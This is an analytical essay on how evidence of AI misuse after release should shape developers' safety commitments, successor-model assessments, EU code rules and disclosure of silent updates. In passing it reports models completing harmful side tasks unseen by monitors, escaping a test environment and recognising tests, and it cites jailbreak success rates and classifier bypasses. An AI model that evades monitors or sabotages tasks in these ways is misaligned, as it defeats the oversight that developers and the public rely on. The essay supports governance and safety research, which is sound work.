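| *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* | Classifiers, monitoring, vetting for exemptions | Strengthen classifiers after a jailbreak; possibly restore them for an exempted customer; possibly remove protections from a model below the threshold |
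| *Path to Astra* | Refusal training, classifiers, limited access to cyber abilities | Investigate and address new jailbreaks; reduce interruptions and expand access |
| *Managing frontier AI risk* | Safety reviews, outside testing | Pause a research model's work if it reaches the internet |

Of the six such statements, two would loosen the safeguards, one concerns individual customers, one concerns research models, and two are about jailbreaks. Of the two about jailbreaks, only Anthropic's includes even a rough deadline. None of the six is a complete conditional commitment about misuse, which would commit a developer to restrict a released model for everyone, or to withdraw it, if people misuse it in a particular way.

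OpenAI makes a related promise in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its obligations under the EU AI Act. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has promised to review its reports on each model at least every six months and revise them if the model's capabilities or risks change. Evidence of misuse could lead to a revision, but this would not in itself restrict the model.

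### An example of a complete commitment

The following commitment is hypothetical, and all its numbers are invented. It concerns a model that can run commands on a computer, like the model used in the 2025 espionage campaign.

| Part | Illustrative commitment |
|---|---|
| Observable trigger | An investigator confirms from the records that somebody used the model inside a network without the owner's permission, and that the model ran most of the commands. |
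| Threshold | Within 90 days, one group breaches at least three organisations, or two unrelated groups breach at least one each. |
| Deadline | The developer acts within 72 hours of confirmation and publishes a notice within 30 days. If the investigation is still open 20 days after the first alert, both periods start then. |
| Action | A stricter cyber classifier applies to all accounts without verification, and flagged requests go to an older model. |
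| Who decides | The head of safety applies the measure without needing approval. Only the board can lift it early, and it has to publish its reasons. |
| Successor | The next model gets the same restriction until an outside tester confirms that its safeguards stop the attack. If the model is already on sale, the 72-hour deadline applies to it too. |

In the espionage campaign, Anthropic confirmed a handful of intrusions, which would probably have met the threshold. If the investigation ended on 25 September 2025, as assumed earlier, Anthropic would have had to apply the stricter classifier by 28 September, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have launched with it the next day. The public notice would have been due by 25 October, after the launch but 19 days before the actual report. If the investigation instead ended on 30 September, the classifier could have reached Sonnet 4.5 as late as four days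 after its release.

The 20-day rule exists because the developer controls the trigger and could otherwise avoid acting by never finishing its investigation. But the rule would sometimes restrict a model over a case that turned out to be harmless.

Legitimate security workers would bear much of the burden. A low threshold could leave them with a restricted model most of the time, because largely automated attacks had become common by September 2026. But a higher threshold would miss serious cases. Investigators might also reasonably disagree about whether Claude "ran most of the commands" in a break-in that a person directed step by step. A developer could replace that test with the number of organisations breached, which is easier to count but a weaker measure of how much the model contributed.

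### Whether the promises hold

Critics argue that developers rewrite their conditions when those conditions start to constrain them. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post about the release of Opus 4, accused the company of changing an earlier commitment. A reader wondered whether the release had technically broken the original promise, since Anthropic had described the new protections as precautionary and had not decided whether the model crossed the threshold.

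If a developer adds protections before establishing that a model is dangerous, other duties that depend on that finding may never take effect. Anthropic was right to protect Opus 4 while it was unsure whether the model was dangerous. But a policy could avoid this loophole by applying every duty as soon as the developer cannot rule out the danger, and by setting a deadline for settling the question.

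Anthropic rewrote its policy more extensively in February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped the promise to hold back models unilaterally. The company argued that fixed thresholds had proved ambiguous and that one developer could not maintain the strictest safeguards alone while others moved ahead. Opus 4 supports the first point, since Anthropic could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold. That uncertainty is also evidence against relying on capability thresholds alone, because investigators can count breached networks more easily than they can measure "significant" help to a novice.

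The timing of OpenAI's rewrite looks worse, because the company announced it 11 days after it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical. Fortune had already reported in July that experts were asking whether OpenAI had crossed its own red lines. One of them, Nathan Calvin, pointed out that the framework requires safeguards to be in place before development can continue. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the company as admitting that its rulebook was outdated.

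OpenAI did have a reason to write new rules, though. Its models had escaped a test environment that it had trusted, and many of the changes added controls. On 1 September it also judged Astra against the existing definition of Critical instead of raising the threshold. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards. These decisions are hard to explain if the conditions are only for show. But OpenAI kept the power to decide for itself when a condition applied and when it had done enough to meet it.

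In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI is honest about competitive pressure here, but the clause means that the least careful developer can weaken the promises of the others.

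Outside rules offer only partial help, because requiring a company to have a policy does not stop it from changing what the policy says. Fortune notes that the Preparedness Framework is voluntary, although the EU AI Act has required frontier developers to adopt some policy of this kind since August 2025.

A commitment attached to a single model could be firmer than one in a general policy. Developers have good reasons not to fix their rules for a decade, but most models stay on sale for less than two years. A developer could promise that the conditions it publishes at launch will apply until that model is retired, with changes applying only to later models. It could still tighten the safeguards at any time. Since the public cannot see the evidence, an outside reviewer with access to the records could confirm whether the conditions had been met.

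### Slower releases

Developers could also leave more time between models. If the 2025 spies used Opus 4.1, an interval of 100 days would have been just long enough for the public to learn of the campaign by the next flagship release. At that interval, Anthropic would release about 3.7 flagship models a year, compared with 5.3 at its median interval. If the spies used Opus 4, the interval would have needed to be 175 days, or about two releases a year.

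Waiting also carries a safety risk. OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra was much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, so delaying Astra would have kept customers on a model with weaker safeguards for longer. But anyone who did get past Astra's protections could do far more damage with it. A developer could avoid part of this trade-off by adding the new safeguards to the old model while delaying the new one.

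The competitive harm is harder to measure. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described OpenAI as having fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of rivals and of models with published weights. But GPT-6 Astra came out 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, a shorter gap than OpenAI's median of 75 days, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed 75 days later even though OpenAI had held back the version in between. OpenAI says its stricter evidence requirements slow releases. So far, the delays have not made its flagship releases less frequent, though a reputation for slowness could still lose it customers.

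A company that waited 100 days each time would take a bigger risk, because competitors could release one or two models during each wait. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for developers to act jointly and for governments to change developers' incentives. In *AI policy window*, OpenAI also promises to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. A shared minimum interval would remove much of the disadvantage for participants. Compliance would be easy to verify because release dates are public. However, developers outside the agreement could still use the time to catch up.

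## Carrying findings from one model to the next

Even if developers released models less often, some evidence of misuse would arrive after a successor was released. A developer can still use that evidence in the risk assessment of a later model. Every case of misuse involves a person with a method, a model with certain abilities, and safeguards that did or did not work. A finding carries over to a newer model to the extent that the people, methods, abilities or safeguards it depends on are still present.

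### Attackers and their methods

People who misuse models don't change their aims when a developer releases a new model, and much of what they have built works with any model. An attacker's software usually specifies the model by name, so the attacker can often switch to a successor by changing one setting.

The 2025 espionage campaign shows that this kind of finding can last. Ten months and six flagship models after describing the group's methods, Anthropic found the same methods in use among every class of attacker it investigated. Newcomers no longer have to build the software themselves, because public hacking tools such as PentAGI reproduce much of it. The description stayed useful even though Anthropic never said which model the group had used.

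Findings about who can use a method carry over less well. The first known user of the method was a suspected state group, but by September 2026 criminals and a lone activist were using it too. Anthropic concluded that investigators can no longer tell who is behind an attack from its sophistication. A risk assessment that assumed only states could run such campaigns would have been out of date within a year.

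Technical indicators go out of date even faster because attackers can have AI agents rebuild their malware whenever a security product detects it. A description of how a group works therefore usually stays useful longer than a list of its domains and files.

### Safeguards that failed

Developers often use the same classifiers, account checks and settings for several models, so a fault in one affects every model that uses it. The setting that switched off Anthropic's biological classifiers for its contractors is the clearest published example, because it stayed in place through at least five flagship releases.

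A weakness in how a model itself responds is less likely to survive retraining. OpenAI's test results for cyber jailbreaks give a rough idea. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41% of the requests in OpenAI's collection, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, failed to refuse 8.5%. Even if every request that got past Astra had also got past Sol, the share of successful attacks that carried over would have been only:

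8.5 / 41 ≈ 21%

The share could be higher for jailbreaks outside the collection, because OpenAI may have trained Astra to resist jailbreaks similar to those in it. But the result suggests that a developer should retest old jailbreaks on each new model instead of assuming that they still work or that retraining has fixed them.

Some safeguards protect only one model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a defence against distillation for the text a model writes between tool uses. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrites medium-length passages as shorter paraphrases so that a competitor cannot train on the originals. Anthropic tested its distillation defences by fine-tuning other models on real transcripts. With the defences on, these models gained clearly less on programming and cybersecurity tests, but the results for biology were mixed.

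On 15 July 2026, Anthropic was using this defence only for Fable 5. For a few days after launch, a bug had weakened the defence on one of the platforms offering Fable 5. That finding does not apply to Opus 4.8, which did not have the defence. It would matter for Fable 5.1 if Anthropic used the same software for that model.

### How much a model helped

Uplift found in an older model is usually a minimum for a more capable model with equal safeguards. Let *H*(model) be the harm a person can do with a given model, and *H*(none) the harm the same person can do without AI:

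uplift = *H*(model) − *H*(none)

If the newer model does every relevant task at least as well and its safeguards block no more, then *H*(new) is at least as large as *H*(old). *H*(none) is the same in both cases, so the newer model's uplift is at least as large too.

Anthropic assesses uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an attack. One case in its September report involved suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. With a more capable model and the same safeguards, the same people should have needed no longer. But Anthropic doesn't say how long the attack would have taken without AI, so readers cannot calculate the uplift.

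The rule fails if the newer model has better safeguards, as Fable 5 appears to have. It can also fail for a particular skill, because a model can be more capable overall and still be worse at that skill. In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) tested whether models could complete a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, Claude Sonnet 3.7 succeeded in 11% of attempts and the newer Claude Opus 4 in none. Opus 4 kept mentioning the side task in its reasoning, even when told not to. Without this visible reasoning, Opus 4 did better than Sonnet 3.7, succeeding in 17% of attempts against 11%.

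Measured uplift also depends on what a model is compared with. Some assessments compare it with whatever other tools are available, which can include free AI models. As those tools improve, the uplift from any one model can shrink even while the total harm grows.

### No misuse found

A lack of known misuse carries over poorly, partly because it often says little about even the first model. Suppose that people start a serious misuse operation with a model once every 200 days on average, a rate invented for illustration. If the operations start independently of one another, then:

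chance of no operation in *t* days = *e*^(−*t*/200)

After 65 days, Fable 5's exposure time up to the end of August 2026, the chance is 72%, so Anthropic's near-total lack of Fable cases would be unsurprising even at this rate. The chance would fall below 5% only after about 600 days, and Claude Opus 4 was on sale for only 389. The calculation also assumes that investigators find every operation.

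A model's long record without misuse may not apply to its successor. If people left the old model alone because it was not capable enough, a more capable model removes that reason. If safeguards stopped them and the new model has the same safeguards, the record is more reassuring. The number of blocked attempts helps tell these explanations apart.

Not finding a problem in one model is better evidence about the next when people have looked hard for it and the models are similar. For its pilot report, Anthropic relied partly on experience with Sonnet 3.7. Its staff and outside researchers had spent at least several person-years examining that model for signs of dangerous goals, and had found no incident suggesting that it had seriously attempted the kinds of sabotage in the report. Anthropic considered Opus 4 only moderately different from Sonnet 3.7 and took "some partial reassurance" from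 this record.

### Old models inside new products

Evidence about a superseded model can also apply directly to a newer product that uses it. If Fable 5's classifiers flagged 95% of dangerous requests, as in the earlier invented example, up to 19 out of 20 would be rerouted to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 would then share that model's weaknesses, unless Anthropic put further checks on the rerouted requests.

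Fable 5's defence against distillation also depended on Haiku 4.5 to paraphrase text. If somebody found a way to make Haiku 4.5 copy passages word for word, the finding would apply to Fable 5's protection, whichever model the threat report named. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

Developers also use older models to monitor newer ones. During Opus 4's first week of use inside Anthropic, Sonnet 3.7 reviewed more than 95% of about 15,000 Claude Code sessions, and a researcher then read the 50 or so most suspicious. In an early test, Sonnet 3.7 caught half of the staged attacks at a setting that raised false alarms on about 0.1% of real traffic. A trick that fooled Sonnet 3.7 would therefore have been useful evidence about how well Anthropic could supervise Opus 4.

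A developer cannot drop findings about an older model when it releases a successor, or even when it stops selling the older model. It first has to check whether the older model is still answering, rewriting or reviewing anything out of customers' view.

### The scope clause in Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic's pilot report contains one of the most detailed published attempts to decide in advance when a conclusion about one model applies to the next. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. It then listed 13 claims that would have to remain true for that conclusion to cover a later model, and gave examples of what would put each claim in doubt. The table shows seven of the claims.

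| What had to remain true | What would put it in doubt |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has checked every widely used model for dangerous goals and related abilities | It puts a newly fine-tuned model into broad use without another check |
| These checks can detect dangerous goals | A model that passed them attempts an unexpected and seriously misaligned act |
| Tests of covert abilities are good enough | A new method cuts a model's failure rate to less than half of Opus 4's |
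| New abilities do not defeat the checks | Reasoning improves by as much as three months of early-2025 progress |
| Progress is gradual | A model gets five times the reinforcement learning, or gains equal to five times the computing power |
| Many people can see what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff can see its behaviour in a setting where sabotage is possible |
| No major government relies heavily on Claude for important decisions | Credible reports show a government that has Claude using any language model this way |

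Several of these conditions depend on events after release, so new evidence could end the coverage without a new policy from Anthropic. The conditions also partly restrict how much small improvements can add up. The limit of five times the computing power applies to each step from one covered model to the next, so two fourfold steps would pass even though they amount to a sixteenfold increase. But Anthropic measured the three months of progress from Opus 4 itself, so the steps can't add up indefinitely.

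The three-month limit also made the report's coverage short. If progress continued at the early-2025 pace, coverage would end around 22 August 2025, three months after Opus 4's release. Anthropic finalised the report on 26 October. After a lighter set of checks, it decided that the report covered Opus 4.1, released 75 days after Opus 4. It did not extend the report to Haiku 4.5 or to Sonnet 4.5, which came out 130 days after Opus 4 and was Anthropic's newest flagship when the report was finalised. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable, and both models were more likely to recognise when somebody was testing them.

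METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and would also be low for other models within the report's scope. The reviewers found the reasoning for the scope sufficient, but they drew on unpublished information about the difference between the two models when they agreed that Opus 4.1 fell within it. Other readers could not check this because Anthropic had withheld the details to protect commercial secrets.

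METR also thought Anthropic should have made clearer which evidence was critical to its conclusions. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a new finding undermines a conclusion. METR's main disagreement was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims "instinctually", without visible signs in its reasoning, though METR considered this unlikely.

The pilot report is a useful template for assessing misuse, but Anthropic could not reuse it unchanged. It excludes harm in which people's malicious intentions play a central role. It also leaves out most evidence from Opus 4's use after release, because Anthropic wanted the argument to apply to later models. A scope clause for misuse would need conditions about people and safeguards, for example that the same classifiers run on every route to the new model, that no more people have access to it than to the old one, and that investigators know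 of no reliable jailbreak.

Carrying findings from one model to the next is worth trying because full analyses take so long. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the pilot as six months of work that drew on information from hundreds of people. At its median pace, Anthropic would release two or three flagship models in that time. It still wrote a separate sabotage report for Opus 4.6, again setting aside harm that people intend.

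### The EU's rule for similar models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they are meeting their obligations under the EU AI Act, contains a more permanent rule. Its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lets a developer do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. According to the European Commission, this chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

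The older model must first qualify as a "safe reference model" for the risk in question, which requires three things:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has passed a full assessment and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards.
- There are "no other reasonable grounds to believe" that its risks are unacceptable.

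The developer then compares the newer model with the older one. The newer model must not create any "materially different systemic risk scenario". Its scores on relevant tests must be no higher than the older model's, except for small increases that do not materially raise the risk. It must also have no known differences, for instance in its safeguards, that could be expected to raise the risk materially. A more capable flagship will usually score too high to qualify, so the rule mainly suits cheaper models and minor updates.

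Later evidence of misuse can stop a developer from relying on the reference model, if it gives reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable. Under the code, developers must consider the risk of large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, so a campaign like the one in 2025 would be relevant even though Anthropic's Risk Reports would not have to cover it. Claude Opus 4 came out seven weeks before the chapter was published on 10 July 2025, so it could have met the first condition without a full assessment under the code. Evidence from real use would then have been even more important.

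Under the rule, no event automatically ends a model's status as a reference. The developer has to decide whether the evidence is serious enough to end it. If the developer decides that the status has ended, it has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete the work it skipped on the newer one. The rule does not restrict the newer model during those six months, although the developer's other duties under the code still apply.

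Six months seems long compared with the code's deadlines for reporting incidents. Once a developer learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, it normally has five days to tell the AI Office. The report must name the model and describe any planned response. Regulators could therefore know within days that a reference model had a problem, but might wait six months for the developer to reassess a model that relied on it. A case like the bird flu research might never be reported to them as an incident, because no serious harm occurred.

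Outsiders have even less opportunity to object. For a similarly safe model, the developer does not have to use independent evaluators or publish a summary of its report. Customers might not learn that the developer relied on an older model, so they would not know that a threat report about that model also applies to theirs.

The rule does appear to prevent developers from carrying conclusions down a long chain of models that each differ only slightly from the last. A reference model released after July 2025 must have undergone the full assessment, and a model that was excused from parts of it as "similarly safe" arguably has not. Developers would then have to compare each new model with one they had fully assessed.

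### What company policies require

Most companies' published policies do not describe how a danger discovered after release should change later assessments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% meant that a policy did not mention the subject, 10% that it barely acknowledged the subject, and 75% that it covered the subject in substantial detail. One researcher gave the first scores on each topic, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

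Overall, Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. The criteria most relevant to carrying findings forward produced these results:

| Criterion | Highest score | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for new kinds of risk after release | Meta and Cohere, 50% | Nine companies at 10% or less, including xAI at 10% |
| Feeding new risks back into the company's models of how harm could happen | Meta, 75% | Ten companies at 10% or less |
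| Checking whether safeguards still work | Anthropic and OpenAI, 43% | Six companies at 10% or less |

Meta did well on feeding risks back into its testing because it promised to design new tests when its work with experts revealed new threats. But its process starts only when a model can carry out a dangerous scenario from beginning to end. A model that did nine tenths of the work, as Claude may have done for the spies in 2025, might not trigger that process.

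These scores measure what companies had promised in their policies. Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for system cards or internal work, so a company could learn a lot from misuse and still score close to zero. They also scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. The feedback criterion covers new kinds of risk, while most misuse evidence concerns familiar ones such as hacking and fraud. Still, a company without a written procedure can leave a finding out of the next assessment without breaking any promise, and outsiders would have no way to notice.

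### Unannounced changes to a model

A finding is also harder to apply to the next model when nobody outside the company knows exactly which version of the earlier model it was about. Developers can change a model's classifiers, its standing instructions or how they route requests without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) calls such a change a silent update if it materially affects users' experience and the developer does not disclose it.

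They measured whether public information would let somebody detect the changes, rather than counting the changes themselves, which outsiders mostly cannot see. They scored nine developers that sell access to models on 29 questions, and seven companies that host models on a separate set. One researcher did the scoring, and the other checked the evidence. The developers averaged 44.4% of the available points. OpenAI scored 62.2%, Anthropic 54.1%, Google 48.6% and Meta 21.6%.

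| What the public can find out | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Names or dates that distinguish model versions | 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| Which version a general model name currently points to | 2 |
| Which announced changes are relevant to safety | 2 |
| The exact version that the developer tested, under a name customers can use | 1 |
| Whether the model now answering is the one tested | 0 |

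Only Anthropic named the tested version, and it received only partial credit. Some of its results on dangerous abilities were the highest scores among several internal versions, including versions without safeguards.

One name can cover many models. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months. Misuse evidence that gave only that name could concern any of them, so readers would also need the date. Safeguards can also differ between hosting platforms. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not have, so a jailbreak that works on one may fail on the other under the same model name.

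Changes to safeguards make a finding harder to interpret even if the model stays the same. Suppose an attacker gets past a classifier in May, the developer replaces the classifier in June without announcing it, and researchers fail to repeat the attack in July. They might conclude that the original report was wrong or that the model resists such attacks. If the developer later put the old classifier on a new model, the finding from May would apply again, but nobody outside the company would know. The EU code would treat the May and July versions as different when models are compared, because versions can differ in their safeguards alone.

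The developer's own investigators can usually look up which version was running, so this problem mainly affects outsiders. Companies also have a reason not to announce a new classifier, because attackers would then know when to start looking for its weaknesses. But a developer could publish when a change was made and which part it affected without explaining how the new version works. Abraham and Bucknall propose disclosing changes to parts such as classifiers and routing within a fixed time. They also show that exact version labels are practical. Replicate, a hosting company, gives each version an identifier calculated from its contents, so a researcher can later confirm that the version is the same.

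### A findings register

A developer could keep a register of its findings and report the status of each open one in every new system card. The developer would state that the finding still applies, that it has fixed the problem, that the finding doesn't apply to the new model, or that it doesn't yet know. It would give a reason for each status and, where it doesn't yet know, a date by which it expects to find out.

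The example below is hypothetical, but the incident comes from Anthropic's September 2026 report, and the card dates and the retention rule are real. The answers, the assessment of the cause and the condition for closing the entry are invented.

| Part of the entry | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Finding | Criminals used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. |
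| Kind | Attackers' method and failed safeguard |
| Version | The exact model and classifier versions, with the dates of use |
| What it depends on | A key works for several models, and monitoring does not notice that a different person is using it. |
| Claude Opus 5.5 card, 22 September 2026 | Still applies. The same keys give access to this model. Anthropic will test a new alarm for sudden changes in how customers use their keys. |
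| Claude Fable 5.2 card, 9 November 2026 | Partly fixed. The alarm now runs on all requests, and Anthropic keeps 30 days of records. It missed two of ten staged thefts. |
| Condition for closing | An outside tester uses staged stolen keys on every platform, and Anthropic stops each one within 24 hours. |

The Opus 5.5 card came out 12 days after the threat report, so Anthropic would have had little time for new tests, but it could still have checked whether the same keys worked. By the time the Fable 5.2 card came out, Anthropic would have had 60 days, and readers could have compared its new answer with the old one.

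The register would have to stay short enough to use. Anthropic could combine its 44 cases from September into fewer entries, since many involved the same methods or weaknesses. It could keep dangerous details in a private version for outside reviewers and publish the number of entries it had withheld. An entry would stay open after the original model was retired if attackers could still use the method or a newer product still depended on the faulty part.

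A developer might also be tempted to write "does not apply" too often, especially shortly before a launch. Reviewers could check a random sample of those answers against internal records. For an uplift finding, the developer would have to show better safeguards or a new test result, because greater capability alone would make the problem worse. For an entry recording that nobody had found misuse, the developer would have to state the exposure time and the number of blocked attempts, and restart the count for the new model.
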